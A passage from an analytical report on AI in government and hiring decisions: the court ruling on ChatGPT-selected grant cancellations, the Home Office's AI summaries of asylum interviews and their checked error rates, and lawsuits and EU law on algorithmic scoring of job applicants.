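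The ruling does not forbid agencies from using AI to choose grants or require them to disclose it. McMahon faults Fox and Cavanaugh for not reviewing the outputs, but she does not say how much review would have been enough. Review may not have helped them much, because DOGE had no authority over the grants and the test itself was unconstitutional. Officials who carefully applied the same test by hand would also have lost. The ruling is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other judges.

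### Reasons given at the time

American courts judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. It relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order, and it refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not relied on. The Commission then reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. An agency may therefore keep its conclusion, but it must do the reasoning itself before it defends the conclusion in court.

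To apply this rule, a judge needs the material that the decision-makers used. The government at first produced 27 documents. None explained who had selected the grants or how, and none mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. She later found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

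The new documents changed the outcome. Earlier in 2025, before the plaintiffs had seen them, McMahon concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on the claim that DOGE exceeded its powers. After seeing the emails and spreadsheets, she found that the plaintiffs had proved it. Some messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, could not be recovered, but she refused to penalise the government for the loss, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them.

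The government gave three different sets of reasons for cancelling the grants. The spreadsheets contained ChatGPT's explanations. The letters did not mention DEI. They told each grant holder that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms and that the money was needed for the president's agenda. Nobody had checked whether any particular recipient had broken the terms. In court, the government's lawyers defended the cancellations on grounds of merit and waste.

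Under *Chenery*, reasons that lawyers first put forward in court come too late. The rule is harder to apply to ChatGPT's explanations, because Fox obtained them before the letters went out, so by date alone they were reasons given at the time. But Fox had chosen the direction before he asked ChatGPT. He was already looking for grants to put "on the road to termination", as he described it, and he asked for something that would put them there.

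A rule about timing works best when reasons take effort to write, because the reasons in the file then probably reflect somebody's thinking. With a language model, an official can fill the file with a thousand plausible reasons before signing anything. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government claimed that it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found this reason contrived, because the documents showed that the minister had wanted the question first and looked for a justification afterwards. McMahon relied on that decision when she explained why she needed the full record. When AI writes the reasons, that record has to include the prompt. McMahon could read Fox's question, and she learned more about the decision from the words "at all" in it than from the thousand answers.

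She did not decide whether the explanations were adequate reasons. That question falls under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. Some of the plaintiffs had relied on the Act, but two emergency orders by the Supreme Court in 2025 cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear such claims about grants, and she left them open. An agency's lawyers could therefore still argue that twenty machine-written words about a short description are an adequate reason for ending a grant. A court that did decide such a claim would ask whether the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem, much as English courts ask what was missing from a summary on which a minister relied.

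On the five questions, Fox and Cavanaugh selected the evidence by choosing to read only the short descriptions. Fox set the weighting when he wrote "at all" in the prompt, and ChatGPT applied it to each grant. Both men also counted it against a project if the grant had been awarded under Biden. The letters bore McDonald's name, though he did not put it there. Fox and Cavanaugh could have opened the applications during their three-week review, but they lacked the expertise to judge them. The NEH's staff had both the files and the expertise. McDonald questioned some of the reasons, but this did not change the outcome.

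The government had to answer to a federal court for the reasoning, and all three men had to explain their actions under oath. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the ruling imposes no personal penalty on either man. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant.

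## The Home Office's AI summaries of asylum interviews

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, decide whether asylum seekers may stay in the UK as refugees. Since April 2026 they have had AI-written summaries of the interviews in which applicants explain what they fear. Unlike ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants, these summaries contain no verdict, and the caseworker still has to decide and write the reasons. But a summary can leave out a fact the claim depends on. The applicant would be most likely to notice the omission, but applicants never see the summaries.

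The Home Office planned its tools, tested them and published the results, so there is evidence about how the arrangement works that did not come from a scandal. By contrast, the Copilot search in Birmingham was unauthorised, and the officials at the NEH improvised.

### Two tools for caseworkers

An applicant counts as a refugee if they have a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion, political opinion or sexuality. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has such a characteristic and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if the applicant goes back. The first decision depends largely on the interview and the second on information about the country.

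The Home Office has a tool for each kind of evidence. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to condense the interview transcript, which can run to fifty pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. All asylum caseworkers have had Asylum Policy Search since July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's answer to an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

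### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office piloted both tools in 2024. Each pilot ran in two offices and compared caseworkers who had the tool with a smaller group who did not. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the figures.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October | October to December |
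| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript. Of the 37 minutes, caseworkers saved about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. In a press release quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), the government later promised savings of "up to an hour per case". This looks like the sum of the two averages, but the pilots took place in different offices and neither measured the effect of using both tools.

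Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summaries. In the first phase, 26 of the 60 answered the survey. The Home Office left out the second phase's results because six people replied. Of those 26 first-phase respondents, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

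Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers received it. They judged 9 per cent to be inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office withdrew these summaries, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

### Whether the summaries affected decisions

The Home Office concluded that the summaries neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. It based this on a sample of decisions from both groups, which assessors checked using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. A similar proportion passed in each group, and none of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool.

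This result is hard to apply to ordinary use because the specialists had already removed the flawed summaries, so the pilot measured only the effect of the better 91 per cent. Without the specialists, caseworkers would also receive the other 9 per cent, which are the most likely to cause a wrong decision. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, said in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that a human in the loop may still decide on the basis of an inaccurate summary. Nobody tested whether caseworkers would catch the errors. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time the specialists spent checking.

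The samples were small enough to hide a considerable effect. The Home Office does not state how many decisions the assessors checked, but they checked only some of the 429 cases logged in the summaries pilot. Even if they had checked all 429 and about 60 per cent had passed, chance alone could have made the two groups differ by up to about 11 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a smaller effect. Because they checked fewer cases, the actual margin is wider.

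The assessments are also open to doubt. Senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck the technical specialists' quality assessments. Tuckett (2026), the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* that only 38 per cent of the rechecks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the year to October 2025. This was an improvement on the year before, when the summaries pilot took place. Tuckett also could not reconcile his own figure for the decisions that met the quality standard, 54 per cent, with the Home Office's 62 per cent.

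The Home Office looked for overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that the available evidence should have led the person to reject. None of the eleven caseworkers it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But a caseworker who misses a fact because the summary left it out doesn't know it is missing. Experiments on overreliance avoid this problem by measuring what people decide instead of asking them.

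None of this shows that the summaries do harm. Tuckett's inspectors found that caseworkers were already recording and assessing relevant facts poorly. In an internal review in 2025, the Home Office found that 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum had too little evidence behind them. Caseworkers were making these mistakes when the interview tool was not in general use, and a good summary might help an inexperienced caseworker notice more.

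A better test would compare which facts caseworkers find with and without a summary, and would leave the flawed summaries in. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson also argue that the Home Office should measure how well the tools pick out the facts that matter to a claim, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. They wrongly assume that the pilots compared how many claims had the same outcome, whereas Calibre records whether a decision passed a quality check. But their criticism still holds, because a similar pass rate does not show whether the summaries contained the important facts.

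### The missing source references

The designers left source references out of the pilot's summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for the relevant passage, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

If 23 minutes is 32 per cent of the usual time, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it. But a caseworker who wants to be sure that a summary has left nothing out has to spend the usual 72 minutes reading the whole transcript, on top of the time spent on the summary, so the tool saves no time. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent, because otherwise the summaries would have little purpose. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, similarly argues that the tool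 saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

They may be right, but the pilot does not prove it. The caseworkers still spent 49 minutes on the transcript, enough to read fifty pages at about a page a minute. People who know what a case is about can read faster without skipping anything. Some users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker returning to an interview they conducted weeks earlier may need only a reminder. However, the interviewer does not always decide the claim, and for a new reader the summary may be the first account of the case. The published figures don't show how much of the 23 minutes saved came from faster reading and how much from unread pages.

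Source references would make it much quicker to check what a summary contains. If a summary made twenty statements and each took half a minute to check, the caseworker would need ten minutes and keep more than half the time saved. As in the fire-door example, though, references would not reveal what the summary had left out.

The barristers suggest that software could index the transcript instead of summarising it, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes being tortured because of his sexuality. An index can also miss a passage, but it directs the caseworker to the applicant's own words. This is valuable because language models tend to miss material in the middle of a long text and, as the barristers note from earlier research, have trouble with ambiguity and with what a speaker implies. People describing torture or their sexuality to an official may well leave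 a lot implied.

The policy tool seems to be better at providing source references. Caseworkers in the pilot reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, although the barristers assume that it has no source references either. The Home Office also requires caseworkers to open the full country document, but this does not guarantee that they read it. The Home Office left open the possibility of adding references to the interview tool later. Illingworth writes as if the live version still lacked them, but his evidence is the pilot evaluation.

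### What a caseworker has to know

The Home Office's main defence is that the interview tool is only an aid. Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, said in the answer on Parallel Parliament that nobody can use it to decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence first. Quality assessors also ask whether the caseworker considered every document submitted to support the claim.

The law also requires this. In an asylum case in 2000, the Court of Appeal judge Stephen Sedley wrote that decision-makers have to "take everything material into account", including what the applicant said and reports on the country. The government's Immigration Rules impose a similar duty.

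English law lets ministers read less than their officials do, because they could not read it all. In 2005 the Court of Appeal considered a challenge by the National Association of Health Stores to a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy. Officials had not told the minister everything about the expert evidence. The court held that a minister does not automatically know what his officials know. He may rely on their summary, but his decision can be unlawful if the summary leaves out something important enough. The court upheld the ban because this omission was not important enough.

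By the same reasoning, having the transcript in the file or having software process it would not help a caseworker. The barristers reach this conclusion in their opinion for the Open Rights Group, writing that the caseworker personally has to consider the relevant facts. A caseworker also has less excuse than a minister for relying on a summary, because at least one official has normally read the evidence summarised for a minister, while it is possible that nobody has read the evidence summarised by AI.

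The barristers see no legal problem with a caseworker using a summary if the caseworker still properly considers the whole transcript. From what they know of the tools, they also do not think caseworkers are unlawfully delegating their decisions to software. They see a danger when a caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript and the summary omits a relevant fact. A court could then find that the caseworker ignored relevant evidence or made a material error of fact, and either can make the decision unlawful.

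The barristers also argue that the Home Office had to find out how well the tools worked before introducing them. Under the *Tameside* duty, public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves, and the barristers consider this duty especially strict here because a mistake could send somebody back to torture. They say the Home Office should have measured the tools' error rates, biases and effects on decisions, and compared the tools with alternatives such as better-organised country notes. The pilots covered some of this. Specialists counted the faulty interview summaries, but for the policy tool the Home Office published only how confident users were.

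The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control and to have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. According to the barristers, merely rubber-stamping the output would not satisfy this. They doubt that the Home Office has a legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, but they expect courts to consider it when judging whether a department acted reasonably and fairly. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, but the Home Office introduced both tools across the service after it was published.

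The legal dispute therefore depends mainly on whether caseworkers read the transcripts. The rule that they must is weak evidence that they do, because they also have targets to meet. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main decision-making offices was meeting its quality targets. In Tuckett's survey, 84 per cent of caseworkers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. The barristers want technical measures that make caseworkers look at the original evidence, and a record of each step, which could settle whether a caseworker had read the transcript in a particular case.

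### What applicants are told

Applicants or their lawyers can get the interview transcript and recording, and can correct the transcript. They do not get the summary or learn that there is one. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister in July 2026, confirmed in August that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used". The Home Office had said earlier that it saw no need to tell them because the tool was an additional aid and caseworkers still had to review the full transcript.

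The barristers think this is likely to be unlawful. They argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case, how it is using it and what the summary contains. They also rely on data protection law, which gives people the right to see their personal data and have mistakes corrected. Immigration control is exempt only where these rights would be likely to hinder it, and the barristers cannot see how showing applicants a summary of their own interview would do that.

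The Home Office could reply that caseworkers have always made private notes without being expected to send them to applicants. The comparison is fair if the caseworker reads the transcript, because she can then correct the summary as she would her own notes. If she doesn't, the applicant may be the only person who could spot an error in the summary.

The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt for the interview summaries, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. The prompt's wording could matter as much here as it did at the NEH. Applicants and their lawyers cannot find out whether it includes an instruction to look for contradictions in an applicant's story or to list the applicant's reasons for fear.

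Applicants can normally appeal against a refusal to a tribunal, where a judge may notice a fact that the caseworker missed. But neither the judge nor the applicant would necessarily learn that an AI summary had left out the fact, so the tribunal could correct the decision without addressing the cause of the error. Tuckett found that the Home Office gets no regular feedback from tribunal hearings about the quality of the original decisions.

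Each appeal also costs about £4,000, according to a report in The Times cited by the barristers. If a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour (an assumed figure), one extra appeal in every 133 cases would cancel the saving from the full hour per case promised in the press release.

### Checks since the rollout

Specialists checked every summary in the pilot but now check a small sample. Between April and July 2026 they examined 203 summaries, and 45 (22 per cent) failed. A second review of 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns found 30 failures, or 15 per cent of the whole sample. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group considers both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent.

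This comparison is shaky because the specialists used different tests in the pilot and the live checks. In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or missing information. In the live checks, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or lower for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A summary that omits an arrest could therefore pass if the rest of it is accurate and useful, while a summary with no errors could fail for being unhelpful. The share of summaries that lack an important fact could be higher or lower than 22 per cent.

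Even so, a substantial minority of the sampled summaries failed the Home Office's own test. In the pilot, the specialists removed failing summaries, but they now check so few that most of the failing ones presumably reach caseworkers.

The Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3 per cent, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases in those four months. The case estimate may be much too high. The Home Office had fewer than 50,000 asylum cases awaiting a first decision in November 2025, and it has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. Even if there were only 7,000, the specialists would have checked about 3 per cent.

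Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15 per cent of 7,000 summaries were not fit for use, about a thousand were bad. Some caseworkers may have noticed problems without reporting them, and others may have noticed nothing, but the number of reports does not show how often each happened. Caseworkers will hardly ever report an omission, because they would have to know about the missing fact.

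The Home Office has stopped all testing of the policy tool, as Turley confirmed in August. The department logs every question that caseworkers ask it, according to an earlier ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Someone investigating a wrong decision could therefore at least see what the caseworker had asked about the country.

The overall figures do not yet show the promised gains in speed. EIN reports the Open Rights Group's calculation that the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Many other things affect these numbers, including staff turnover, which Tuckett put at 42 per cent a year. The numbers therefore do not prove that the interview tool slows anyone down, but they make it harder to justify the risk by pointing to faster decisions.

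### Who answers for a summary

Several people and one piece of software select the evidence in an asylum case. The interviewer chooses the questions, and Tuckett's inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers, so some facts may never enter the transcript. The model and the Home Office's unpublished prompt then determine what goes into the summary. The caseworker can read the transcript to find facts the summary left out. The caseworker also decides how much weight to give each fact and issues the decision for the Home Office.

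The caseworker could also check the summary, but this takes time and skill. Tuckett found that the Home Office had recruited many caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence, and that those who left typically did so after about 11 months. Applicants know their own stories best but have no access to the summaries.

So far nobody has had to answer for a particular summary. Two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, asked eleven written questions about the tools between March and August 2026. Ministers had to reply, but they face no penalty for an incomplete answer, and the Open Rights Group found some of the replies contradictory. Tribunals that hear appeals against refusals may not learn that a summary exists. The borders inspector may become better placed than MPs or tribunals to hold the Home Office to account. His office has asked the Open Rights Group for more information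 while choosing next year's inspections, according to a WIRED story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The office has not confirmed that it will investigate the tools.

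## Ranked job applicants and the right to an explanation

Asylum seekers do not see the AI summaries of their interviews, and job applicants rarely see the score or ranking that led to their rejection. A ranking can depend on a value judgement even if every fact behind it is right.

Suppose an employer scores two applicants on skill and experience, each out of ten. Applicant A gets 9 for skill and 5 for experience, and applicant B gets 6 and 9. If skill counts for 60 per cent and experience for 40, A comes first with 7.4 points to B's 7.2. If they count equally, B comes first with 7.5 to 7.0. The order changes when the weight given to skill crosses four sevenths, or about 57 per cent, and two sensible recruiters could easily choose weights on opposite sides of that figure.

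If a language model ranks the same two people without stating any weights, the employer can't say which value judgement put A first. There may not have been a consistent one, since even the order in which the applications are listed can affect a model's ranking.

Most of the law on this subject comes from disputes about non-generative systems, which produce scores or labels rather than written reasons. The American companies Workday and Eightfold face lawsuits over tools that match applicants to jobs, and two European rulings concern credit scores. Courts have been working out what a person is owed when software scores them. The same question arises when a language model ranks applicants, although there is usually less to inspect.

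### The claim against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that all of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday but did not sue any of the employers.

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) describes Mobley's allegation that he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 in the morning and was rejected less than an hour later. He also alleges that he did not get a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there on contract. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco thought it plausible to infer from the night-time rejections that software had made the decision. A judge at that stage of a case assumes that the alleged facts are true, so she was not ruling that software had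 in fact rejected him. A simple filter set by the employer, such as a question about a licence, could also reject someone at that hour without AI.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She let Mobley continue with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage regardless of intent. He has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage, but he does not have to show how the software weighted his qualifications.

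The weights could matter later, when Workday defends itself. Under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, a defendant can justify a practice with unequal effects by showing that the job requires it. An employer that counted skill for 60 per cent can try to prove that skill matters that much in the job. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a weighting they cannot state. Title VII also lets applicants challenge a whole decision-making process if its parts cannot be separated, so an opaque ranking gives a company less protection than one might expect.

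### Whether the supplier or the employer decides

Workday first argued that it only sells software, while discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies. Lin accepted this in January 2024 because the complaint had too little detail about what Workday did. In July 2024 she allowed an amended complaint to proceed. The relevant laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a company can itself be liable if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants.

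At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college, to employers who don't know this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless agents could be. This is the kind of responsibility gap that philosophers describe, but a court could close it by interpreting the word "agent" in a statute to include the supplier.

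Workday still maintains that employers decide. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Employers can turn the AI features on or off, or ignore them. But an employer that uses a matching tool and sees an applicant rated "low" has not chosen how much each skill counted, and may have no way of finding out.

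The defence is much stronger where the employer sets the criteria. If a recruiter enters weights of 60 and 40 per cent and the software only multiplies, the recruiter has made the value judgement. Lin drew a similar line when she wrote that Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, were "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, would also distinguish suppliers whose software takes a substantive part in the decision from those that provide, say, a database with no scoring. This seems the right place to draw the line, because a supplier whose software sets how much each qualification counts has made part of the hiring judgement.

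Under the law of agency, an agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it. Chang considers how a supplier could use this rule to deny being an employer's agent, on the grounds that the employer can't inspect or direct its software. This argument would be stronger the more secret the software was. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if unused, and that employers keep such a right because they can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule them. These powers may satisfy the legal test, but an employer could have them and still be unable to explain a particular ranking.

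It can be hard to separate the employer's contribution from the software's, as with one of the tools in the case. Mobley alleges that Workday's Assessment Connector detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If so, the bias came from the employer's past choices, and the software applied it systematically to later recommendations. Workday said in court that the product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but it offered no evidence for this at the time.

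Federal agencies have meanwhile lost interest in such cases. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Neither step changed the statutes, and Chang argues that Lin's theory rests on their wording and on the ordinary law of agency. For now, though, it is mostly up to rejected applicants and their lawyers to hold suppliers to account.

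### Who was actually scored

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday had objected that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) compares this objection with Workday's own account of its Candidate Skills Match tool, which extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin considered it enough that the software took part in the decision, even if it could not reject anybody by itself.

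She also held that, however much weight each employer gave to the software's results, the applicants shared the question of whether it put people over forty at a disadvantage. But the standard for this first step is low, and its only consequence was that applicants would receive a notice. A Workday spokesperson criticised the ruling to KEYT, a local television station, correctly saying that it "relies on allegations, not evidence".

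Lin has since extended the age claim to two more tools. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Both came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. In June 2026 Lin also let most of the applicants' claims under Californian law proceed, although many of the applicants live and applied for jobs outside the state. As lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants allege that Workday designs, trains and runs the tools at its Californian headquarters.

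In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to approve a class action over race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to break up the group with age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

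Workday's arguments show how little applicants know about whether AI was used on their applications. To belong to the group bringing the age claim, applicants must show that one of the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Of the employers in the applicants' written statements, 112 had switched on at least one of the three tools and nearly 500 had not. On those figures, fewer than one in five employers used the tools, and an applicant could not tell from a rejection email whether the employer was one of them. Workday also says that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

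Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. But people joined the lawsuit because employers kept turning them down, so one would expect rejections in both groups whether or not the tools discriminate. A proper test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers that used a tool. Nobody seems to have made this comparison because, according to Workday, the data the applicants' lawyers obtained do not include anyone's age. Workday also says the applicants' own expert declined to give an opinion on whether the tools caused the outcomes.

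If Workday's account is accurate, the age claim still lacks its central evidence. But missing data can't show that the software treated older people fairly. Lin has not ruled on any of this, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### The right to see and dispute a score

Two other applicants are seeking access to the score itself. On 20 January 2026 they sued Eightfold, a Californian company whose software ranks applicants for employers including Microsoft and PayPal. They argue that its reports on applicants are consumer reports, the legal category that covers credit reports and background checks. If they are right, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 would require disclosure and the applicant's authorisation. Applicants could also see the report and dispute mistakes before an employer acted on it.

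The complaint alleges that Eightfold secretly compiles files on applicants, partly from outside sources, and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person has looked at their applications (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026). An Eightfold spokesperson said the company relied only on information from candidates and employers, adding, "We do not scrape social media and the like" (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*).

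Jacobs also reports Eightfold's statement that its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. Both statements can be true if the company built the model from other people's profiles but scores each applicant only on information from the applicant and the employer. In that case, an applicant could correct every fact in her file and still receive a score shaped by the profiles of people she knows nothing about.

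Either side could win the legal argument. The Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to provide reports to others. A score looks like an evaluation, but Eightfold may argue that it provides software to employers and is not in the business of selling reports. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports this argument, saying that a company does not become a reporting agency because customers store personal data in its database. The comparison is weak if the allegations are true, since a database doesn't predict who will succeed in a job. The piece's argument that courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information is more convincing. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the applicants' view in guidance issued in 2024, but withdrew it under the Trump administration.

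Winning would help some applicants more than others. Suppose the software gave applicant B a 6 for skill because it had missed a certificate, and the right mark was 6.5. With skill weighted at 60 per cent, the correction would raise B's overall score from 7.2 to 7.5 and put her ahead of A. But if the 6 was correct and B objects that experience should have counted for more, she has no mistake to dispute.

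### European rulings on credit scores

European law goes further towards requiring an explanation of the weights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic behind them. Companies could try to avoid both rules by saying that the software only produces a score and somebody else decides.

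After a bank refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients, the banks, made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to, since it had not made the lending decision.

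This is close to Lin's reasoning about the supplier and the employers who know nothing, though the two courts were interpreting very different laws. The ruling's logic should also cover an outside company's score for job applicants, since an employment contract is a contract. But SCHUFA scored people on its own account, and if a supplier only processes applications on an employer's behalf, the duty to explain may fall on the employer. Either way, somebody would have to show how much the recruiter relied on the score. Recruiters who interview only people marked "strong" draw strongly on it, while those who read every application and often disagree with the label probably do not. Experiments on hiring recommendations give some idea of how people use such advice, but a court would need evidence about the particular employer.

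The second ruling deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not meet this requirement. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

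In the example with two applicants, the employer could tell B that she would have tied with A if she had scored a third of a point higher on skill or half a point higher on experience. B can work out from this that skill counted one and a half times as much as experience. She then knows which value judgement went against her and can contest it without seeing a formula.

A competitor could do the same sum, so suppliers object that explanations give away trade secrets. The objection is partly right when there are only two criteria, but when hundreds of criteria affect one another, a few such answers to one applicant would reveal very little of the model. The Court of Justice did not dismiss the objection, but it requires a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.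 This seems fair, because an authority can read the formula without publishing it.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for anyone who ranks applicants with a language model. The employer can rerun the ranking with B's skill mark changed and see whether B's rank changes, though it may need to repeat this many times because the model's answers vary. Sending B the model's own explanation would not be enough unless the employer had reason to think it accurately described how the model ranked B.

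### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out cases in which a person makes a real decision with the help of a score. The EU's AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems by their degree of risk, covers these too. It classes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, and three of its articles divide the work:

- Article 14 requires suppliers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output and overrule it, and to stay aware of the risk of overreliance.
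- Article 26 requires the employer to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it.
- Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the employer. It has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

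The logs and the duty to tell applicants would have settled much of the argument over who was scored in Mobley's case. Article 86 is less certain to help applicant B. An employer might say that the software produced a shortlist, that a recruiter read it and that the main elements were skill and experience. That answer may satisfy the article's wording, but it omits the 60 and 40 per cent figures. Courts could follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and require a fuller explanation, but they have not yet had to decide.

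None of this protects applicants now. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, and the duties for recruitment systems will now apply from December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't count on it before then either.

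An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may eventually have more duties than one that buys a specialised tool. Under the Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose such as this can take on a supplier's obligations. It would then have to meet the design requirements for a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Few small employers are likely to realise this.

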